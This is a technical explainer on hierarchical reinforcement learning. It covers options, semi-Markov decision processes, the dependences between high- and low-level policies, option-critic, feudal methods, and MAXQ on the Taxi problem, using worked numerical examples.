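# Hierarchical reinforcement learning: how policies at different timescales depend on one another

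## Options, subgoals and decisions that last many steps

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task between policies that work at different speeds. A high-level policy occasionally decides what to do next, and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions that carry out each decision. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed such a hierarchy, made up of managers and workers, in 1993. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) set out the options framework, the formulation that most researchers have used since.

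Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program, or a robot running one) learns by trial and error in an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Actions at this finest level are called primitive actions, and each time step is a primitive step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. When the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

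The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the average of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$ The value of a state, $V(s)$, is that average when the agent starts in $s$ and follows its policy. It equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, a recursion known as the Bellman equation.

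Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup. It drives to the kitchen, opens a cupboard, grasps the cup and carries it back, receiving a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step. Its controller issues a motor command every 0.03 seconds. If the task takes 30 seconds, a flat policy, which is a single policy that chooses every primitive action, makes 1,000 decisions. If the robot's intent changes only every 3 seconds, a high-level policy makes 10. Bista (2026) gives the same calculation for a drone on a 30-second mission in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*.

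With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ at the start. A hierarchy doesn't change this, because ten decisions lasting 100 steps each discount the reward by the same amount. But the high-level policy makes only ten choices before the reward, so fewer choices could explain why the reward didn't arrive. The low-level policy must still solve the whole problem of controlling the motors.

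### What an option consists of

An option is a sub-policy with conditions for starting and ending it. Sutton and colleagues write it as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ chooses primitive actions while the option runs. The termination function $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. Their example was an option for opening a door, and the robot's cupboard option is similar. Its initiation set contains the states in which the robot's gripper is empty and a closed cupboard is within reach. Its policy makes the robot reach for the handle, grip it and pull. Its termination function is 0 while the door is moving, and 1 once the door is open or if something pushes the robot out of reach.

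The initiation set and the termination function can also reduce the number of states an option's policy must cover. In another example from the 1999 paper, a policy for docking with a battery charger needs to cover only the states from which the charger is visible, provided the option can start only in those states and ends whenever the charger drops out of sight. A single primitive action is also an option, one that always lasts one step, so a high-level policy can choose among both motor commands and long manoeuvres.

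Engineers usually want an option to have a time-out, such as giving up if the door has not opened after 200 steps. A termination function that depends only on the current state cannot count steps, so Sutton and colleagues also allow semi-Markov options, whose decisions may depend on everything since the option began. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), describes a substitute that needs no counter, in which the option has a constant chance of ending at each step. A chance of 1 in 200 gives the same average duration as a 200-step limit. This only roughly replaces a time-out, because about 39 percent of attempts would stop within the first 100 steps, even if they were going well.

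The survey notes that authors tend to specify only the parts of the triple their work is about. Many published systems let every option start in every state and end after a fixed number of steps. The word "skill" is used even more loosely. It usually means a sub-policy trained for one subtask, such as grasping, and it may come with no stated initiation set, even though its designers have assumed something about where it can start.

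### Call-and-return and the semi-Markov decision process

The standard way to run options, known as call-and-return, resembles a subroutine call in a program. The high-level policy picks one of the options available in the current state. That option controls the robot until its own termination function ends it, and the high-level policy chooses again only after that.

Under call-and-return, the robot's primitive actions depend on the active option as well as the current state, whereas under an ordinary policy they depend only on the state. Suppose the robot's fingers are around the cup, a few centimetres above the shelf. It should lift the cup if it is running the option for picking up and lower it if it is running the option for putting down. To predict the next motor command, an observer needs to know which option is active, and that depends on what happened earlier.

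A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision problem in which each choice may last a varying number of steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run until it ends, is an SMDP when viewed only at the moments of choice. Its states are those of the MDP, and its choices are the options. An SMDP also needs an expected discounted reward for each choice in each state, and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. These exist because, once an option starts in a given state, its policy, its termination function and the environment's probabilities determine the odds of everything that can happen until it ends, regardless of what came before that state.

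Planning and learning methods designed for semi-Markov decision processes (SMDPs), in which choices vary in length, also work on options and keep their convergence guarantees. The proof assumes that the policy inside each option stays fixed and that the agent runs each option to completion. If learning changes the policy inside an option, the SMDP above it changes too. If the agent breaks off an option early, the end state and duration depend on what triggered the break, so the distributions computed for the complete option no longer apply.

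To plan with an option the agent needs a prediction of its consequences, which Sutton and colleagues call its model. The model has two parts. One is the expected discounted reward collected while the option runs:

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of steps the option $o$ takes when it starts in state $s$. The other covers where the option ends and when:

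$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})\,\gamma^k$$

The second quantity looks like a probability, but the factor $\gamma^k$ makes it smaller the longer the option takes, so a slow success counts for less than a quick one. With these two parts the value of choosing an option takes the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')$$

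Suppose the option opens the cupboard door after 100 steps with probability 0.8, and otherwise times out after 200 steps, leaving the robot exactly where it began. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the open door gets weight $0.8 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 0.724$, and the failed attempt gets $0.2 \times 0.999^{200} \approx 0.164$. The weights add up to 0.888 rather than 1 because of discounting over the time spent. The robot receives no reward along the way, so $r(s,o) = 0$. If an open cupboard has value 0.55 and the robot tries again after each failure, the value $V$ of standing in front of the closed door satisfies $V = 0.724 \times 0.55 + 0.164\,V$, which gives $V \approx 0.48$. This calculation involves one decision, whereas the same calculation on primitive steps would involve hundreds.

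### Goals as the names of options

A robot's high-level policy can choose among four options by number. Many current systems are more flexible. The high-level policy outputs a subgoal, which is a state or a description of a state, and a single low-level policy tries to reach whatever subgoal it receives. In Bista's notation, the high-level policy draws a goal, $g \sim \pi_H(g \mid s)$, and the low-level policy draws actions that depend on it, $a \sim \pi_L(a \mid s, g)$.

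Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIRO and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. Every $c$ steps the high-level policy issues a goal $g_t$, which is a desired change in the positions of the robot's body and limbs. At each step the low-level policy receives its own reward, $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$, which is the negative of the remaining distance. A fixed rule then subtracts the progress made from the goal, so that the target stays put in space while the robot moves. For example, suppose a robot arm has to deliver a cup that stands 30 centimetres in front of its gripper. The first goal is "30 forward". After a step that covers 4 centimetres, the low-level reward is −26 and the goal becomes "26 forward". The low-level policy can learn from this reward long before the robot has ever delivered a cup.

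With its goal fixed, such a policy is an option: it can start in any state, acts according to $\pi_L(a \mid s, g)$, and ends after $c$ steps. Because its ending depends on elapsed time, it is strictly a semi-Markov option. Other systems use different ending conditions. In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) use a language model as the high-level policy, with goals written in words, and a subgoal ends when the agent achieves it or reaches a step limit. They note that this also produces an SMDP.

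Klissarov and colleagues distinguish an option from its identifier, the label the high-level policy uses to select it. The identifier may be a number in a list, a point in a continuous space, a goal, a line of code or an English sentence. Goals are useful identifiers because similar goals require similar behaviour. Practice at reaching 30 centimetres forward therefore also helps with reaching 31, and one neural network can represent infinitely many options.

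Naming an option by its goal also has a drawback that numbering it does not. The goal describes where the option should end, and the option's model records where it does end, but nothing in the definition makes the two agree. For example, if a high-level policy selects the goal of having the gripper inside a locked cupboard, the option will run for its $c$ steps and end somewhere else.

### Temporal coupling and its four dependences

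Ten decisions are easier to get right than a thousand only if the outcome of each one matches the high-level policy's estimates, and that depends on much besides the decision itself. Temporal coupling is an umbrella term for cases like this, where success at one timescale, or in one part of a task, depends on decisions made at another.

The phrase has no settled definition in the literature, where "coupling" tends to mean something narrower. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, use "coupling problem" for a mismatch between the subgoals a high-level planner produces and the ones a low-level controller can reach. Carta and colleagues use coupling to mean that the two levels' training objectives depend on each other. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous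 Driving* (2025), strong coupling is a design aim, with the fast policy taking the slow policy's guidance as an input and the fast policy's rewards helping to update the slow one. All three uses concern the fit between an upper and a lower level, and leave out how one skill affects the next and how long a choice binds the agent.

The low-level policy depends on the high-level policy's commands, which determine what it has to do and from which states. If the high-level policy always parks the robot to the left of the cupboard before it calls for a grasp, the grasping policy practices only from the left and may fail from the right. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, model the two levels as separate decision processes, with one high-level step for every $T$ low-level steps. The low-level state contains the real state,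 the current goal and a counter. The goal stays fixed until the counter reaches its end, when the high-level policy supplies the next one. The high-level policy's probabilities are therefore part of the low-level policy's dynamics, which makes the high-level policy part of the low-level policy's environment.

Competence dependence runs the other way. What a high-level choice achieves depends on how well the low-level policy carries it out. In Manenti and Iannelli's equations, the probability that a goal chosen in one state leads to a given next state is a sum over all possible paths of $T$ primitive steps, and each path's weight includes the probability that the low-level policy takes those actions. Changing the low-level policy can therefore change all of these probabilities. In the cupboard example above, if the chance that the door opens drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the value of standing in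 front of the cupboard falls from 0.48 to about 0.39, though the high-level policy and the kitchen are unchanged. Nachum and colleagues had to deal with the same effect during training, when a goal came to produce a different movement because the low-level policy had learned in the meantime, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. Competence dependence also affects finished policies. Grislain and colleagues point out that each level can be well trained by itself while the pair fails.

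These two dependences form a circle. Carta and colleagues describe the ideal outcome as a pair of policies, each the best available given the other, but a bad pair can satisfy much the same condition. Suppose a second cup stands on a table at the far end of the flat. Early in training the robot is clumsy with cupboard doors, so the high-level policy learns to send it to the table. The cupboard option then gets no more practice and stays clumsy, which makes the long trip to the table the right choice given that low-level policy. Nothing in training pushes either level to change, so the robot keeps walking past the nearer cup.

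Hand-off dependence holds between consecutive sub-policies, because each must start from the state the previous one left. If the cupboard option's termination condition is met when the door is only half open, the grasping policy begins with the door in the arm's way and may fail, even though both skills work when tested separately. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), a study of simulated household tasks, distinguishes whether a skill looks complete from whether the resulting state is ready for the next skill.

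Skills run in sequence can succeed less often than their separate success rates predict. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a humanoid robot went through a door and then walked to a target object. The success rates of the two tasks in isolation multiply to 89 percent, the rate expected if the tasks were independent, but the chain achieved 71 percent. In simulation, the robot got through the door in 85 percent of the chained runs and reached the object in 83 percent of those, which gives the 71 percent. The door's position varied between scenes, so the robot came out facing different directions, and sometimes the object was out of view when the walk toward it began. Longer chains can do much worse. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) covers simulated three-skill chains whose skills succeed 79 percent of the time on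 average from their usual starting states. On some of these chains, 7.6 percent of runs completed all three skills.

In commitment dependence, the length of a commitment determines how fast the high-level policy can react. Suppose the robot has started a 3-second option for reaching into the cupboard, and one second later somebody takes the cup. Under call-and-return, the high-level policy does not choose again for another two seconds, or about 67 primitive steps. The low-level policy still reads the state at every step, so it can steer around a hand or follow a cup that slides along the shelf. But it cannot look in another cupboard, because that is a different option.

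Designers accept the delay partly because choosing an option takes a lot of computation. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a high-level decision may involve a search through possible plans or a long passage of reasoning by a language model, and a longer option spreads that computation over more steps. The table shows how different commitment lengths would affect the 30-second errand if the unexpected event is equally likely to happen at any moment.

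| Time between high-level choices | Choices in 30 seconds | Points where a hand-off can occur | Average wait until the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 5 | 4 | 3 s |
| 3 s | 10 | 9 | 1.5 s |
| 1 s | 30 | 29 | 0.5 s |
| 0.03 s | 1,000 | 999 | 0.015 s |

In the last row there is no hierarchy, because the high-level policy chooses at every primitive step. Each row further up the table has fewer choices to learn and fewer hand-offs that could fail, but the robot reacts more slowly. Interruption, which stops an option before its own termination rule would, lets the robot use long options and still change course, but only if something checks while the option is running whether it is still worth continuing.

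## How each level of a hierarchy is trained

The value of opening the cupboard was easy to calculate because the example supplied the option's model. A robot that is still learning has no such model, so it has to estimate the value of its options by running them. The high-level policy usually learns these estimates from the task reward, such as the 1 for delivering the cup. Designers can train the low-level policy on the task reward too, give it a separate reward for reaching subgoals, or train it beforehand and then stop changing it. Each choice addresses some of the four dependences but not others.

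### Q-learning over options

Q-learning is a standard method that stores an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step it moves one estimate part of the way toward a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next state. Sutton and colleagues apply the same rule to options, with an adjustment for the time an option takes. If option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps and ends in $s'$, the update is

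$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here $R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k$ is the discounted reward collected over the $k$ steps, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose an option runs for 4 steps with a reward of −1 at each, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best option in the state where it ends has an estimated value of 10. The discounted rewards add up to $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 = -3.439$. The value of the end state, discounted over 4 steps, is $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.561$. The target is $-3.439 + 6.561 = 3.122$. If the old estimate was 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the new estimate is $2 + 0.25 \times (3.122 - 2) \approx 2.28$.

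This update carries information about the end state back across four steps at once. Sutton and colleagues tested the effect in a small simulated maze of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of all moves went in a wrong direction. Each room had two options, one for walking to each of its hallways. Agents with these options reached the goal much sooner than an agent with only primitive moves, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent restricted to the hallway options did worse than the others in the long run, because none of its options ended at the goal and it could reach the goal only by chance. Q-learning over options converges to the best values that the available options allow, which can be lower than the best values possible with primitive actions.

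The method also makes few updates from its experience. An option that runs for 100 steps produces one update, for that option in one state, and only when it ends.

### Learning from every step inside an option

Intra-option learning updates the estimates after each primitive step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998), in *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, explored ways to learn about an option from fragments of experience, without running it to the end. When the agent takes a step from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the update is

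$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\,U(s',o) - Q(s,o)\right]$$

$$U(s',o) = \big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\max_{o'}Q(s',o')$$

The quantity $U(s',o)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ still running. The option continues with probability $1-\beta_o(s')$, and otherwise the agent chooses the best option available in $s'$.

In the four-step example, the state one step before the end has value $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. Going backward from there, the other states have values 6.2, 4.58 and 3.122. Intra-option learning eventually learns all four values, whereas Q-learning over options learns only the value of the state where the option started. But each intra-option update moves information back by only one step. If all four estimates begin at 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, intra-option learning needs four runs of the option to reach 3.122 for the starting state,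 while Q-learning over options needs one.

A single step can also update several options at once, including options that the agent is not running. When the household robot drives down the corridor, the options for going to the kitchen and to the bathroom may call for the same motor commands, so both can learn from that drive. In one of the maze experiments, the agent moved at random and never ran a hallway option, yet its estimates for those options approached the correct values.

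Intra-option Q-learning needs the action to be consistent with the option, meaning that the agent chose it with the probabilities the option's policy would have used. The option must also be Markov, meaning that its behaviour depends only on the current state. This rules out a fixed time limit unless the state includes a step counter. Sutton and colleagues proved that the method converges when the options are Markov and have deterministic policies, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

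Intra-option learning also helps when the low-level policy is itself learning. A recorded run of an option becomes misleading once the option's policy changes, because it shows what the option did under the old policy. Each primitive step within that run is still an accurate record of how the environment responded to an action, so the agent can use the step if the option's current policy would take the same action.

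### Low-level policies that share the task reward

Both methods estimate an option's value without changing how the option behaves. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn these values and improve the options' policies at the same time, using only the task reward. The designer chooses the number of options but doesn't have to supply subgoals or extra rewards. Any option can start in any state.

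In option-critic, the value of running an option is the average value of the actions its policy might take:

$$Q(s,o) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s,o)\,Q_U(s,o,a)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the options' policies, such as the weights of a neural network. $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ while option $o$ is running:

$$Q_U(s,o,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\,U(s',o)\,\big]$$

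$$U(s',o) = \big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the rewards $r$ and next states $s'$ that the action can lead to, and $V(s')$ is the value of letting the high-level policy choose again in $s'$.

To improve $\theta$, option-critic uses a policy gradient, a formula for how the expected total reward $J$ changes when the parameters change slightly:

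$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} = \sum_{s,o} d(s,o)\sum_a \frac{\partial\pi_\theta(a\mid s,o)}{\partial\theta}\,Q_U(s,o,a)$$

The weight $d(s,o)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ with option $o$ running, with later visits discounted. For each pair of state and option, following the gradient shifts probability toward the actions with higher $Q_U$. The agent estimates the gradient from the steps it takes, and implementations usually subtract $Q(s,o)$ from $Q_U(s,o,a)$ to make the estimate less noisy.

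Suppose the robot can open the cupboard with a gentle pull or a hard one. The gentle pull opens the door fully in 100 steps and leaves a state worth 0.55. The hard pull takes only 60 steps, but the door bounces half shut and the next grasp often fails, so the resulting state is worth 0.40. With $\gamma = 0.999$, $Q_U$ is about 0.50 for the gentle pull and 0.38 for the hard one. If the option's policy picks each half the time, $Q(s,o)$ is about 0.44, and the update makes the gentle pull more likely. The value at the end of the option reflects how likely the next grasp is to succeed, so this design accounts for hand-off dependence, provided the value estimates are accurate.

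Bacon and colleagues recommend learning the values quickly and changing the options slowly, so that the value estimates can keep up with the options. They tested option-critic in the four-room maze, moving the goal from a doorway to a random place in one of the rooms after 1,000 episodes. The agent learned the original task about as quickly as two flat learning methods and recovered faster than they did after the goal moved. In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) used a simulated hopping robot that had to jump over or slide across slippery blocks. Of the agents tested, including one with a flat policy, only an agent with two options and a penalty for switching between them learned to get past the blocks.

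Competence dependence remains in option-critic, because each improvement to an option changes the return the high-level policy gets from choosing it. The low-level policy also depends on the high-level policy's commands. If the high-level policy never chooses the cupboard option, $d(s,o)$ is zero for that option in every state, and the option's policy gets no updates. The robot that has learned to walk to the far table can therefore keep doing so. Commitment dependence is also unresolved, because option-critic learns when options end, and without a penalty for switching, options trained on the task reward tend to become shorter.

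No level of the hierarchy can learn from the task reward until the robot has received it, either. If the robot has never delivered a cup, it has no basis in its experience for preferring one motor command to another.

### Low-level policies with their own reward

A separate reward for reaching the subgoal gives the low-level policy a learning signal on every attempt. Dayan and Hinton built the hierarchy in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) on a principle they called reward hiding. Each level is rewarded for carrying out the command from the level above, even if the command was a mistake, and gets no reward for helping the overall task in some other way. Low levels can therefore become competent before the system has ever reached its final goal. Under a second principle, information hiding, each manager (a level that gives commands) needs state information only in as much detail as its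 own choices require.

Dayan and Hinton tested this in a maze that they repeatedly divided into quarters, down to single squares. Each region had a manager, which could order a move to the neighbouring region in one of four directions or a search for the goal inside the current region. Every level used Q-learning, with the command from above as part of its state. A manager updated its estimates only if the levels below had carried out their orders. Without that rule, a manager that ordered a move south might learn that south was a bad choice just because the level below had gone east instead.

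In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the hierarchy was slower than flat Q-learning at first, because many low-level moves achieved nothing that the higher levels had commanded. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster, and a similar pattern appeared after the experimenters moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either method. They also noted that each manager must learn to satisfy every command it could receive, including useless ones. This extra learning is useful mainly when the tasks change.

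Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks. Their system, FuN, has a Manager that sets goals and a Worker that chooses primitive actions. The Manager's goal $g_t$ is a direction of movement in a learned description of the state, and the Worker earns an internal reward for moving that way:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

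The cosine is 1 when the movement and the goal point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, if the state is a position on a floor, the goal is "east" and the robot has moved 3 metres east and 4 metres north, the cosine is $3/5 = 0.6$. In the experiments, $c$ was 10.

The Manager learns from the task reward, through the update

$$\nabla g_t = A_t\,\nabla_\theta \cos\big(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

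where $\theta$ now stands for the Manager's parameters. $A_t$ is the difference between the total reward that followed and the total the Manager had predicted. If the robot did better than predicted, the update turns the goal toward the direction in which the robot actually moved, in this case north-east. If it did worse, the update turns the goal away from that direction.

This update skips over the Worker's individual actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that the update is a correct policy gradient if the Worker's movements follow a particular probability distribution centred on the goal direction. They expect this assumption to hold better as the Worker learns to follow goals. An untrained Worker may move in directions that have little to do with its goals, so the update still depends on the Worker's competence through this assumption.

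FuN departs from reward hiding only in that its Worker maximises $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, the task reward plus an internal reward, where $\alpha$ is now a weight, not a step size. In experiments by Vezhnevets and colleagues, a version trained only on the internal reward scored lower than FuN. A version with no internal reward, whose Manager learned from gradients passed up through the Worker, did worse still. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, FuN solved the first room in fewer than 200 million observations, while a flat network needed more than 300 million. The learning curves average the five best agents out of at least 100 runs with different settings, so they show what each method can do after a wide search. The best weight for the internal reward varied from game to game, and Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has yet thoroughly examined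 how to balance the two rewards.

An internal reward alone does not address hand-off dependence. Suppose the cupboard option receives a reward of 1 as soon as the door is half open. The hard pull is worth $0.999^{60} \approx 0.94$ and the gentle pull about 0.90, so the option learns to pull hard, which makes the grasp that follows harder. Designers can reduce the problem with an exit reward, which is higher when the option ends in a state that suits the next one.

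Reward hiding weakens the low-level policy's dependence on the high-level policy, because the low level can learn even from a badly chosen command. The low level still practises only the commands it receives, from the states where it receives them. Competence dependence also affects HIRO, which, like the related system HAC, addresses it by changing the goals attached to past experience. Commitment dependence varies with how the system issues goals. FuN's Manager produces a new goal at every step and the Worker follows a sum of the most recent ones, so a change of direction takes effect gradually over about 10 steps.

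### Skills trained beforehand and frozen

Designers can avoid non-stationarity by training the low-level policy first and freezing it. The options are then fixed, as the SMDP theorem requires, so Q-learning over options regains its convergence guarantee.

The frozen skills may come from a library in which engineers trained each one separately for a job such as grasping. An agent can also develop skills without any task. Klissarov and colleagues describe a method called DIAYN (short for "Diversity is All You Need"), which gives each skill a label $z$ and trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The reward for skill $z$ is

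$$r^z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct label and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing it blind. With ten equally likely skills, a state that lets the discriminator name the right skill with probability 0.8 earns $\log(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.08$. A state that tells it nothing earns 0. The skills therefore learn to visit different states. Their effects can still be hard to predict, which makes them hard to run in sequence, and a later method called DADS addresses this by rewarding skills whose outcomes a learned model can predict.

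Many recent systems extract skills from recorded data, such as robot logs. An encoder network compresses each $H$-step segment of a recording into a short code $z$, and a decoder network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the code and the current state. The decoder serves as the low-level policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, and the high-level policy learns to pick a new code every $H$ steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) uses a method of this kind as a baseline. Such methods usually need recordings that include the actions, as *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) points out, so they can make little use of video alone.

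The recordings can train the high-level policy too. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes its skills and then turns each recorded segment into one high-level experience, made up of the first state, the code that best describes the segment, a reward and the last state. The high-level policy can learn from these before the agent has gathered much experience of its own. *Goal-Oriented Skill Abstraction for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fixed list of skills instead of continuous codes, and can train the skill decoder and the high-level policy in parallel because they operate independently. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a fixed list, and trains four kinds of high-level policy on the same converted data.

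Each converted experience treats the recorded last state as the outcome of choosing code $z$ in the first state. This is accurate only if the frozen decoder, which serves as the low-level policy, would have reached that state. Where the decoder imitates the recording poorly, the high-level policy learns from outcomes that the decoder cannot produce.

Freezing the skills stops competence dependence from shifting during training, but it also prevents any weakness in them from being corrected. Hand-off dependence remains a problem because the high-level policy can run two skills in an order that never occurred in the recordings, so the second may start from a state unlike any it was trained on. The low-level policy can no longer adapt to the commands it receives, and a choice that lasts $H$ steps still delays the high-level policy's reactions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door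 that is stuck and opens only with an unusual push and jiggle. A frozen skill trained on ordinary doors may fail on it every time. The high-level policy can learn to take another route, but the skill cannot learn the new movement.

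## Why the best sub-policies may not make the best whole

More training would not cure the cupboard option of its hard pull, because its objective leaves out everything that happens after the option ends.

The flat optimum is the best behaviour possible with primitive actions and no hierarchy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines two weaker standards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each sub-policy is the best for its own subtask, given the sub-policies it can call.

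Suppose the household robot has to get from a room to its charger elsewhere in the home in as few steps as possible. The left exit is 3 steps away, and the charger is 10 steps beyond it. The right exit is 5 steps away, and the charger is 4 steps beyond it. The hierarchy has one sub-policy for leaving the room and another for going from an exit to the charger. If the first only has to leave the room as quickly as possible, it takes the left exit, and the trip takes 13 steps. This is recursively optimal, because neither sub-policy can do its own job faster. The hierarchically optimal policy takes the right exit and needs 9 steps. Now suppose the robot could also reach the charger in 7 steps by climbing over a low barrier, but the designer didn't let the sub-policy for leaving the room use the climbing action. The flat optimum is then 7 steps, but training within the hierarchy can't find it.

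The flat optimum is never worse than the hierarchical one because, as Klissarov and colleagues note, primitive actions alone can always express the best policy. The hierarchical optimum is never worse than a recursively optimal policy, because the hierarchy allows that policy too. There is no fixed limit on how much worse the recursively optimal policy can be. If the left exit had 1,000 steps beyond it, the sub-policy would still take it. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives examples of tasks that are compatible with a hierarchy, but on which a learner that relies on it still incurs a loss on the order of the task's whole length.

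A subtask that can end in only one state cannot go wrong in this way. Dietterich says this is why earlier researchers had not noticed the problem.

### MAXQ and the Taxi problem

Dietterich's method, MAXQ, aims for recursive optimality. For each subtask, the designer specifies the states in which it ends, the actions and smaller subtasks it may call, and, if needed, a reward for ending in particular states. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask.

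MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts. If the agent is carrying out subtask $i$ in state $s$ and calls a smaller subtask $a$, the value of that choice is

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while $a$ runs, and the completion value, $C(i,s,a)$, is the expected reward from the end of $a$ to the end of $i$. $V(a,s)$ splits in the same way at each lower level, down to a primitive action, whose value is its expected immediate reward. The sum excludes any reward after $i$ ends.

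In Dietterich's Taxi problem, a taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to one of the four. The reward is −1 for each action and 20 for a delivery. The root task calls two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate, to drive the taxi to a given marked square.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, whose destination is 7 moves from the pick-up point. The move north is worth −1. Completing Navigate after that move adds 0, because the taxi has arrived. Completing Get adds −1 for the pick-up. Completing the root task adds 12, which is 20 for delivery minus 7 for the moves and 1 for the put-down. The total is $-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$.

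This split is useful because each part depends on only a few facts. The best route to a marked square is the same whether or not the passenger is on board, so one Navigate policy can serve both Get and Put. Flat Q-learning stores 3,000 values for this problem, one for each of 6 actions in 500 states. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state, but only 632 if each subtask uses only the parts of the state relevant to it. Much of the reduction comes from Navigate, which drops from 8,000 values to 400 because it needs only the taxi's square, the target and the direction of the move. Storing the value of completing the root task after Get takes 16 numbers instead of 500, because Get always ends at the passenger's square, wherever the taxi began. This last reduction requires undiscounted rewards, because with discounting the value also depends on how long Get takes, which depends on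 where the taxi started.

In a harder version of the problem, the taxi sometimes slipped sideways and the passenger sometimes changed destination after pick-up. With the smaller state descriptions, MAXQ reached the hierarchical optimum after about 40,000 steps, and flat Q-learning took about twice as long to reach the same level. Without them, MAXQ was slower than flat Q-learning. The recursively optimal policy was as good as the hierarchically optimal one here, probably because each subtask could succeed in only one place. With more training, flat Q-learning could do better than the hierarchy, which responded slowly when the passenger changed destination because it did not reconsider its choice of subtask.

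The memory savings also require that some of the state can be ignored. In a maze of hallways and intersections where every part of the state mattered, MAXQ stored 52,043 values, more than three times as many as flat Q-learning, although it still learned about ten times faster.

Recursive optimality also may not determine how well the whole task goes. If both exits in the charger example were 4 steps away, the sub-policy could take either, and the trip would take 14 steps or 8 depending on the exit. Dietterich's proof that MAXQ converges to a single recursively optimal policy therefore needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* points out that without such a rule, there may be many recursively optimal policies with different values.

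### Exit rewards

An exit reward is the credit a sub-policy receives for the state where it ends, on top of any reward along the way. Dietterich calls it a pseudo-reward. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, include it in every task's definition. For options it can be the parent's value of the end state, and for goal-reaching tasks it can be zero. Option-critic uses the parent's value, which Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding rules out.

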